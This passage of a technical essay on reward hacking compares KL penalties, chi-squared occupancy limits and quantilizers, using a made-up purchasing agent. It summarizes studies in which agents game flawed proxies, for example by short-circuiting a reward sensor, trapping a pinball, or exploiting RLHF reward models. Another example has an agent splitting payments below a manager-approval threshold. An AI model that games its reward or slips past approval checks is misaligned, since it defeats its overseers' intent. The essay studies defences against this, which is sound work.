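| Skilled | 0.098999 | 8 | 32.2% |
| Takeover | 0.001 | 12 | 2.4% |

The uncertainty penalty alone made the agent choose takeover every time, so a takeover rate of 2.4% is a large improvement. But it is 24 times the rate among human buyers, and the company loses 100 from each takeover. The company would have done better to copy its buyers, because a plan drawn from the reference distribution has an average true value of 5.2, compared with 3.4 for the agent's plans. The agent's plans do have a higher average proxy reward, 6.1 compared with 5.3.

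A designer can also cap the KL divergence at a fixed budget. For any given rewards, the best policy within the budget has the same exponential form for some value of β. Doubling every reward under a penalty has the same effect as halving β, so the agent moves further from the reference, whereas under a budget the policy stays the same. The policy in the table is about 0.25 nats from the reference. If that were the budget and glitch were back on the list, the agent would choose glitch 2.4% of the time, and never more than 2.7% however high its proxy reward.

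### Reward errors with heavy tails

A budget limits how often the agent can choose an overrated plan, but not how overrated the plan can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how serious this can be in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a language model to produce text that a reward model scores highly, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. They write the proxy reward as true value plus an error and consider the case where the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

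Their proof constructs a policy that raises the total probability of outputs with a reward above some high level t to c/t, where c is a constant, and leaves relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. These outputs are worth at least t each, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL cost is at most roughly

(c/t)·log(1/P(reward > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

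Suppose that the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the new policy raises the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. The average reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

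Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity has a light tail, its average under the new policy approaches its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence goes to zero. If true value has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, some policies have enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, but no more true value than the reference policy. In that case, Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

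The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that an agent trained with a KL penalty is more likely to let both its reward and its divergence grow without limit, which might allow true value to rise as well. They are more pessimistic about a cap on divergence, or the common practice of adjusting β to hold divergence near a target. In their informal model, an agent can change the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. Making the exploits more extreme needn't use any of the divergence budget. Once they are extreme enough, the agent gains more by exploiting slightly more often than by keeping its normal answers good.

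If the error and true value are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as β falls to zero. Without independence, this can fail. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true value follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact for unusually good and unusually bad outputs, but has a large normally distributed error for ordinary ones. The error averages zero at every level of true value, yet an agent that keeps raising the minimum proxy score it accepts ends up with average true value, because the highest scores come from ordinary outputs with large positive errors.

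Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. Most of the measured rewards looked approximately normally distributed, including the medium-sized model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. One test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for texts that would trick the medium-sized model. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny share of possible texts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that true performance fell under optimization, which a light-tailed, independent error would not produce. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value, and they conclude that the KL term alone cannot explain why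 RLHF works as well as it does.

### Limiting the situations an agent reaches

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose two changes. They use a measure of distance that grows faster for rare behavior, and they compare the situations an agent gets into as well as its actions. They start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behavior. When people drive normally, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But an agent that controls a few autonomous cars can raise the average speed by blocking the highway on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

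They call a proxy correlated if it has a positive correlation c with true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward:

gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/c)·[gain in proxy reward / σ_proxy − √((1 − c²)·χ²)].

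Each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. The bound applies only if the agent never does anything that has zero probability under the reference. If the right-hand side is above zero, the agent has improved on the reference in true reward. The bound therefore suggests maximizing proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy·√(1 − c²), so the penalty is weaker when the proxy is better.

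KL divergence uses the logarithm of the density ratio, while χ² divergence uses the ratio itself and so penalizes very unlikely behavior much more. In the heavy-tail example, raising t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but increases the χ² divergence from 100,000 to 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply χ² to the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time an agent spends in each state taking each action. Their glucose simulator shows why states matter. The proxy overweights the cost of insulin, and an agent can give slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would. Each decision looks normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no limit on actions alone can give a lower bound like theirs.

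The purchasing agent makes a single choice among plans and reaches no later states, so its occupancy measure is just the distribution over plans. The correlation between proxy and true value is only 0.03 under the reference distribution, and the theorem's λ is 0.92. With this penalty, and with glitch available, the agent chooses skilled 97.7% of the time, takeover 2.3% and glitch 0.015%. The average true value is 5.5, slightly better than the human buyers' 5.2. If the company set λ to 0.5, takeovers would rise to 3.5% and the average would fall to 4.3. The company needs a good estimate of the correlation to choose λ, and that estimate depends heavily on how it values a few rare takeovers.

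Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator in which the agent sets lockdown rules, RLHF, and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
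|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a limit on departure from the reference policy, every agent did far worse than that policy. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, a KL penalty on actions prevented this but barely improved on the reference. The χ² penalty did better in both, and in the glucose simulator it did nearly as well as training on the true reward. In RLHF, limits on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, and χ² did only slightly better than KL, as measured by a larger reward model that stood in for the true reward.

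In traffic control, a χ² penalty on states without actions scored −2.18 thousand, hardly better than the reference. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states did best, at −10.24. Every score uses the λ that gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure true reward well enough to choose λ this way would have less need of a proxy, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² penalties on occupancy worked over a wider range of λ than penalties on actions.

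### KL terms in current training

Many developers of reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of steps before answering, have dropped the KL penalty. Developers often train these models on problems with checkable answers. A standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question, favors those that score above the group's average, and includes a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the penalty. It argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model without moving it far, but a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from where it started. The reward in *DAPO* is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, so there is no learned reward model to exploit.

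DAPO scored 50 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, while a basic version of GRPO scored 30 with the same base model. The published breakdown attributes this gain to other changes, so it doesn't show the effect of removing the KL term. DAPO still limits how much each update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). The limit is relative to the model just before the update, so many small updates can add up to a large departure from the original model.

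Later work has often removed the KL penalty too. *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long outputs, omits it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the KL-regularized objective as standard and then sets its coefficient, β, to zero. According to *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the penalty may be unnecessary when a program can check the answers, and removing it saves the memory needed for the reference model.

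The change is not universal. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a KL term with a coefficient of 0.001 for problems with checkable answers. Its main experiments on problems without checkable answers use no KL term, although the case for a penalty would seem stronger there. The theoretical analysis in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) keeps a penalty toward a fixed reference policy, and *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) still gives the KL-regularized form as the standard objective. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, the developer sets the strength of the penalty through β, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

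A checkable reward has only two possible values, which removes the danger of the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues describe. It is still a proxy, because a model can reach a correct final answer by bad reasoning. Without the KL term, nothing in the objective favors the reference model's way of reaching the answer.

Dymetman also points out that if every correct answer earns the same reward, an agent that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different ones. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy as β approaches zero is the original model restricted to correct answers, in their original proportions. He also shows how to choose β from a target success rate. With rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy multiplies the model's odds of success by e^(1/β). A model that is right 20% of the time needs its odds multiplied by 36 to reach 90%, so 1/β = log 36 and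 β is about 0.28. But if the network cannot represent the ideal policy, lowering β tends to push it toward a few correct answers, so the penalty doesn't always preserve variety.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first learned to predict the game and to imitate the players. It then practiced inside its world model, with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.3) for departing from a frozen copy of the imitating policy. Hafner and colleagues included the penalty to keep the agent's behavior reasonable. Its policy loss has no separate term for model uncertainty.

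Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without any practice in the real game. It did so in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games, and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. The agents it outperformed only imitated, so the comparison shows the value of practice in the world model but not how much the KL penalty contributed. Dreamer 4's training may also limit exploitation because its policy updates use only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, and ignore by how much. A plan like glitch would therefore get no extra weight for having a predicted reward as large as 50, whereas in the exponential formula a reward that large overwhelms the penalty.

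## Quantilization: choosing at random from the better plans

Under a KL penalty, a high enough reward can outweigh any degree of rarity, which is how glitch came to dominate the purchasing agent's choices. A quantilizer prevents this by using the proxy reward only to rank plans, then sampling from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. Glitch is therefore no more likely to be chosen with a predicted reward of 50 than with one of 13.

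Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher and lead author of the 2016 agenda on mild optimization, introduced quantilization in 2015. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer with a human-like reference distribution as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The objective steers the agent toward useful results, and the reference distribution toward predictable ways of getting them.

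### The algorithm

The designer supplies a reference distribution ρ, a proxy reward and a fraction q. The agent then takes three steps:

1. Rank the plans by proxy reward, highest first.
2. Go down the list, adding up the reference probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. Discard everything below that point and draw one of the remaining plans, in their reference proportions.

If a plan straddles the cut, the agent keeps only the part of its probability that fits. Every plan above the cut has the probability

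π_q(a) = ρ(a)/q.

With q = 1, the agent copies the reference. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that considers only plans with nonzero probability under the reference.

An agent can quantilize without listing every plan. For q = 0.1, it can draw a thousand plans from the reference distribution, score them, and pick one of the best hundred at random. The number of draws needed grows roughly as 1/q, so this takes little computation when q is 0.1 but is impractical when q is one in a trillion.

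In the made-up purchasing example, glitch, takeover and skilled together make up exactly the top tenth of the reference distribution.

| Plan | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Probability with q = 0.1 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Skilled | 0.098999 | 8 | 98.999% | 8 |
| Takeover | 0.001 | 12 | 1% | −100 |
| Glitch | 0.000001 | 50 | 0.001% | 0 |

The expected true value is 6.92, compared with 5.19 for the reference. This comparison favors the method because it uses the best value of q. With q = 0.5, the agent still makes mostly routine purchases and averages 5.38. With q = 0.01, it takes over the supplier accounts 10% of the time and averages −2.8. Any q below about 0.038 leaves the company worse off than copying its buyers would.

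### The limit on expected cost

Let c(a) be the harm that plan a does and the proxy reward leaves out. The designer doesn't know c, except that it is never negative. Since no plan's probability exceeds ρ(a)/q,

E_πq[c] = Σ π_q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (ρ(a)/q)·c(a) = E_ρ[c]/q.

So the expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the reference, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

For the purchasing agent, let c be the amount by which the proxy overrates a plan, which is 112 for takeover, 50 for glitch and zero for the others. The average of c is 0.112 for the human buyers and 1.12 for the quantilizer. The increase is exactly tenfold because both overrated plans lie in the top tenth.

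The limit holds no matter why a plan is overrated, so the same factor of 10 applies to takeover, where the objective is wrong, and to glitch, where the model is wrong. Carey (2019) mentions in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that researchers in model-based planning rediscovered quantilization in 2017, using a learned world model's estimate of performance as the proxy.

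A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do its work, and the bound helps with this weakness too. MIRI points out that a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under the reference distribution, because quantilizing can raise its probability by a factor of at most 1/q.

### Why a quantilizer is the best choice under this limit

Suppose the designer knows only that the cost c averages at most k under the reference. The designer wants to maximize expected proxy reward while keeping expected cost at or below k/q for every c that meets this condition.

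Take any plan a and imagine that it carries all the cost, with c(a) = k/ρ(a) and zero elsewhere. The average under the reference is then exactly k, so the designer can't rule this out. A policy π has an expected cost of kπ(a)/ρ(a), which stays within k/q only if

π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q.

The same argument applies to every plan, so the policy must respect this cap everywhere. (A plan with zero reference probability could have unlimited cost, so the policy must never choose it.) If a policy sometimes picks one plan while a higher-scoring plan is still below its cap, moving probability from the first to the second raises the expected proxy reward without breaking the limit. Only a quantilizer can't be improved this way, though quantilizers may differ in how they divide probability among plans with equal scores.

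Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. A plan can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times its reference probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same worst-case factor as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. In the purchasing agent example, best-of-10 chooses takeover 0.996% of the time, slightly less often than the quantilizer. But 35% of the time all ten draws are routine, and the average true value is only 5.88.

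The right q depends on k. A quantilizer's expected true value is at least E_πq[r] − k/q. In the example, q = 0.1 gives the highest guaranteed value for any k between about 0.004 and 0.304. Above 0.304, the company gets a higher guarantee by copying its buyers.

The agent could also discard the very top of the ranking, where the most suspicious scores are. In the example, removing the top 0.1001% of the reference distribution would leave only skilled, worth 8. But this requires knowledge the designer doesn't have in Taylor's setting, where only the average of c is known. High-scoring plans are then no more suspect than others of equal reference probability, so discarding them lowers the proxy reward without any benefit. A designer who expects errors to grow with the score may do better by trimming the top.

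### Hidden benefits

The proof needs c to be nonnegative, so the proxy may overrate plans but must not underrate them. Carey examined what happens when this fails. In his setting, true value is the proxy reward plus a hidden part I that the designer left out, and demonstrations make up the reference distribution. The demonstrations are adequate if I averages at least −k over them. If I never exceeds some limit C ≥ 0, then

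expected true value ≥ E_πq[r] − k/q − (1 − q)C/q.

With C = 0 this is Taylor's guarantee. With q = 0.1, each unit of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by 9.

Carey proves that copying the demonstrations is the only strategy with any guarantee if I has no limit in either direction. If I has a lower limit but no upper one, either copying or outright maximization gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer between the two does worse.

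Demonstrations can be adequate on average because common actions have large hidden benefits that offset hidden harms elsewhere. A quantilizer may exclude those common actions, losing their benefits while still causing the harms. Suppose that routine orders also preserve the goodwill of old suppliers, worth another 10 that the proxy omits. The human buyers' average then rises to 14.19, but the quantilizer's stays at 6.92 because it never places a routine order.

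MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If half of all everyday plans do 1,000 units of unforeseen good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm, the reference distribution is harmless on balance, but its average harm, ignoring the good, is 500 units. With q = 0.1, the limit on expected harm is 5,000 units, which is useless because no plan does more than 1,000.

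### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn from a reward signal that is wrong in some states. In its example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper measures regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knows the true rewards. If any state's reward could be wrong in any way, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half of the maximum.

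The analysis then assumes that at most m of the |S| states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful, meaning that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ. Even under these assumptions, Bayesian agents can have close to the maximum regret, because they settle on one preferred reward value and the state that supplies it may be corrupt.

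Their quantilizer visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)|S| states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ)|S|). In any other state the agent earns at least δ per step. The product

δ·(1 − m/((1 − δ)|S|))

is largest at δ = 1 − √(m/|S|), where it equals (1 − √(m/|S|))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average regret per step is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

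This agent has no trusted record of human behavior. It chooses uniformly among states, and its safety depends on corrupt states being few compared with good ones. Randomizing over states rather than actions matters a great deal. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice among many actions, where one leads to a good state and all the others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, but one that picks randomly between the two states reaches the good one half the time. For the same reason, sampling among high-scoring policies may not help, since they might all get their reward from one corrupt state. The general version of the agent therefore samples policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. Everitt and colleagues call this version unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every policy that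 depends only on the current state.

One experiment tested the simpler idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
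| Q-learning with softmax choice | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning, which maximizes learned value estimates, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax choice, which favors actions with higher estimates but sometimes takes others, helped only slightly. The quantilizers did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because runs that settled on the corrupt tile earned almost nothing.

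The theorem gives δ = 0.8 for this grid, yet that setting did worst with a single goal tile. Most tiles were worth only 0.1, so the assumption that good states are plentiful did not hold. But an agent equally likely to choose the goal or the corrupt tile should still have earned about 0.45, so the actual agent evidently landed on the corrupt tile far more often than on the goal.

### Tests with human demonstrations

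Carey built three tasks from standard test environments and gave each a flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, the aim is to drive out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, the aim is to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, while the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely.

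He collected 901 human-controlled runs for Mountain Car and 3,835 for Hopper, and took 380 for Video Pinball from an existing dataset. He ranked the runs by proxy reward and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction q. This quantilizes whole episodes without searching for the highest score.

The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks: the car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in every task, but they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while larger values of q brought little improvement. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

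These results also don't follow the theory closely. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where Taylor's guarantee applies, because the hidden part of the reward there is never positive. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates the ideal quantilizer and learns from a sample of the demonstrations. A small q leaves the network few runs to learn from, about four out of 380 when q is 1%.

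More recent papers study related ways of selecting outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines best-of-N and a softer version that can pick any of several high-scoring outputs. It proves that there is a "hacking threshold", a strength of selection beyond which true reward starts to fall, and gives an algorithm that locates the threshold exactly in a toy problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the same problem in models that control robots from camera images and instructions. As the number of candidates grows, the selected one is more likely to have a predicted score that is too high. The paper tests soft selection among 75 candidates as a remedy. Like quantilization, soft selection spreads the choice over several good candidates, but it still gives higher scores more weight.

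The LessWrong forum's entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of risk-averse AI systems said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Carey's method of imitating the best demonstrations is one way to do it for short tasks with many recorded attempts.

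### Many decisions in a row

If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the density ratio of a whole sequence is the product of the ratios at each step, so in the worst case it is (1/q)ⁿ after n steps. With q = 0.1, it reaches 10¹⁰ after ten steps. To keep it at 10 over those ten steps, q would have to be about 0.79 per step. Over a thousand steps, q would have to be about 0.998, and the agent would do little more than imitate the base distribution.

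Suppose that each day, independently of other days, the company's buyers have a one in ten chance of making a payment just below the amount that needs a manager's approval. Ten such payments on consecutive days would let a large sum leave the company unnoticed, but the probability that the buyers do this is only one in ten billion. If the proxy favors these payments, an agent that quantilizes each day's choice at q = 0.1 makes one every day, so the run of ten is certain. An agent that quantilizes complete ten-day plans at q = 0.1 produces that run with a probability of at most one in a billion.

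If each payment caused harm independently of the others, quantilizing each day separately would be fine. Over ten days, the buyers would make one such payment on average and the agent would make ten, which is the usual tenfold increase. The danger therefore comes from combinations of ordinary steps, and a designer who assumes that the harms of individual steps add up will miss it.

Quantilizing whole plans yields less proxy reward than quantilizing each choice separately with the same q. Suppose a task consists of naming two numbers between 0 and 1, the reward is their sum, and the reference picks both uniformly. Quantilizing each number with q = 0.02 gives an average reward of 1.98 and a worst-case factor of 2,500. If the agent instead quantilizes the pair with q = 0.02, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.8, which gives an average reward of 1.87 and a factor of 50.

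The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to Markov decision processes in a way that avoids multiplying the factors. The unknown cost is now a penalty attached to each state, and the designer knows only that it averages at most k over the states the reference policy visits. Let d_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s. The best guarantee comes from the policy that maximizes

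average reward under d_π − k·max over s of d_π(s)/d_ρ(s).

This subtracts k times the largest ratio between the agent's visits to a state and the reference policy's. In a single decision, the solution is an ordinary quantilizer. Over many steps, the agent can't simply keep the top fraction, because it has to pass through some states to reach others and so can't freely choose its share of time in each. With a fixed discount factor, the best policy can still depend on the current state alone, but it may have to choose at random. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that a computer can find this policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Everitt and colleagues' general agent is far less practical.

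Polynomial time is still too slow if the number of states is extremely large, and the method requires a known model of the environment. The method also handles dangerous combinations of actions only if the states record them. If the purchasing agent's state includes a count of recent payments, the buyers almost never reach a state with ten in a row, so visiting that state often would incur a large penalty. If the state omits the count, the formula treats the tenth payment the same as the first.

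### A rare catastrophe may still be too likely

All these guarantees are relative to the reference, and ten times a small risk may be too much. The quantilizer takes over the supplier accounts once in a hundred decisions, while the human buyers do so once in a thousand. The company accepts this risk only because the harm from a takeover is 100. If the harm exceeds about 292, the reference does better than the quantilizer. No gain in purchasing skill would justify the extra risk of a catastrophe that the company could not survive.

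An automated agent may also make decisions far more often than the people it learned from. Suppose that human buyers make ten decisions a day and cause a disaster once in a million decisions, or about once every 270 years. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes a thousand decisions a day could cause one every hundred days. A factor of ten in this increase comes from quantilization, and a factor of 100 comes from the greater number of decisions, which the limit on expected harm per decision doesn't restrict.

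Taylor also considered a version that has low impact in one specified domain but no limit on its impact elsewhere. This could allow more useful optimization for the same risk if the designers know where the harm would occur. Otherwise, they can reduce the risk only by raising q, and most of the benefit soon disappears. To keep the risk from more than doubling, the purchasing company would set q = 0.5 and get an average true value of 5.38, barely more than the 5.19 its buyers already achieve.

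## What each limit guarantees, and against which errors

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a rare catastrophe up to ten times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. Other limits on departure from that distribution allow much larger increases, even if the designer sets them as tightly as possible while still permitting this quantilizer.

### How likely a rare event can become

Let E be an event with probability p under the reference, such as a takeover of the supplier accounts. The quantilizer multiplies the reference probability of each plan in its top tenth by 10 and gives every other plan zero probability. Its largest density ratio is therefore 10, its χ² divergence is 10 − 1 = 9, and its KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Its total variation distance from the reference, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give any event,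 is 0.9.

Now suppose the designer picks one of these measures and allows every policy that departs no further than the quantilizer does. The worst such policy raises the probability of E to some value x and scales down everything else in proportion, because any other rearrangement would use up part of the allowance without making E more likely. The limit then reduces to a condition on x and p:

- Density ratio: x ≤ 10p
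- χ² divergence: (x − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ 9, so x ≤ p + 3√(p(1 − p))
- KL divergence: x·log(x/p) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ log 10, which has to be solved numerically
- Total variation: x ≤ p + 0.9

A limit on support only asks whether p is above zero (or above a threshold), and sets no condition on x.

| What the designer limits | Value for q = 0.1 | Worst case for a 1-in-1,000 event | Worst case for a 1-in-1,000,000 event |
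|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| χ² divergence | 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | log 10 | 43% | 20% |
| Total variation | 0.9 | 90.1% | 90% |
| Support only | – | 100% | 100% |

If the event is a thousand times rarer, the density-ratio bound falls a thousandfold and the χ² bound about 32-fold, but the KL bound only halves. Because KL divergence is logarithmic, a policy can multiply the probability of a very rare event by 200,000 and stay within 2.3 nats.

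The same bounds apply to whatever the designer compares, whether single actions, whole plans or the share of time spent in each state. If the limit applies to each step separately, they do not cover events made up of many steps.

### A bound that ignores rarity

An uncertainty penalty involves no reference distribution, so it needs a different argument. Suppose that some available plan has a penalized score of J. A planner that maximizes the penalized score will do at least as well, so its policy π satisfies

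J ≤ E_π[r] − λE_π[u].

The first term on the right is at most r_max, the highest proxy reward of any plan. If u is at least U whenever E happens, the average of u is at least U times the probability of E. Putting these together gives

P(E) ≤ (r_max − J)/(λU).

In the made-up purchasing example, r_max is 50, λ is 5, and the skilled plan guarantees a J of 5.5. For the glitch plan, U is 20, so the bound is 44.5/100, or 44.5%. This is very loose, since an exact maximizer never picks the glitch plan. The bound has to allow for an agent that earns 50 from everything else it does. It also covers planners that don't find the best policy, as long as they score at least J.

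For takeover, U is 0.5 and the formula gives an upper bound of 17.8 on the probability. Since no probability can exceed 1, the penalty guarantees nothing. Removing glitch from the list lowers r_max to 12, but the bound is 2.6, which is still above 1.

The reference probability p doesn't appear in this formula, so the bound depends on how unfamiliar the event is to the model. The bound for takeover would be the same if human buyers had never seized the accounts, as long as the model predicted the result equally well. If buyers placed malformed orders every day and the model still couldn't predict what followed, the bound for glitch wouldn't change either. An event's rarity matters less as the dataset grows, as with the count-based penalty, or as the model learns to generalize.

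### An adversary that lowers rewards

The expected harm of an event depends on its severity as well as its probability, and the limits also differ in what they assume about the size of the errors. Writing each limit as a game is one way to compare them. The agent chooses a policy, and an imagined adversary then makes the agent's estimates wrong in the most damaging way the adversary's budget allows. An agent that does well in this game is safe against every real error within that budget.

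Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the budget for a KL penalty. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of plan a, with a negative value if it raises the reward. With β as the strength of the penalty, the adversary may choose any Δ for which

Σ ρ(a)·exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

The proof that the penalty covers all of these takes one line:

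E_π[Δ] − β·KL(π‖ρ) = β·E_π[log(ρ(a)·exp(Δ(a)/β)/π(a))] ≤ β·log Σ ρ(a)·exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. So the adversary can take away at most β·KL(π‖ρ), which the agent has already subtracted.

The budget weights each plan by ρ(a), so the adversary uses little of it when lowering the reward of a rare plan. But it can't lower any reward without raising others. When β is 2, raising the rewards of all other plans by 1 lets it lower the reward of takeover by 12, but the reward of routine by only 0.09.

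The worst adversary against the best KL-penalized policy makes every plan equally attractive. With β = 2 and glitch excluded, it changes the values of takeover (12), skilled (8) and routine (5) to 5.64 each. The agent therefore prepares for takeover to be worth slightly less than half its estimated value, but the true value is −100.

Brekelmans and colleagues show the same pattern in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A stronger penalty lets the agent withstand larger changes but lowers the score it can guarantee.

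Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, had already proved a more general result. For a wide class of penalties on an agent's behavior, the best policy under the penalty is also optimal, without the penalty, for some worst-case reward function. An adversary chooses this function and is itself penalized for departing from the given reward, by an amount that depends on which penalty the agent faces. If the agent's penalty is based on entropy, which pushes it to spread its choices evenly, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with the size of the change in reward.

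A quantilizer corresponds to an adversary with a much simpler constraint. This adversary can only lower rewards. If it lowers the reward of each plan a by c(a), the sum of ρ(a)·c(a) over all plans can be at most k, the average error that the designer assumes. It can therefore lower a single plan's reward by as much as k/ρ(a). The table compares the largest possible reduction for each plan alone with that plan's true error. For the quantilizer, k is 0.11205, the true average error in the example. For the KL penalty, the adversary raises the other plans' rewards by 1.

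| Plan | Largest reduction, KL with β = 2 | Largest reduction, quantilizer | True overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Skilled | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Takeover | 12 | 112 | 112 |
| Glitch | 26 | 112,050 | 50 |

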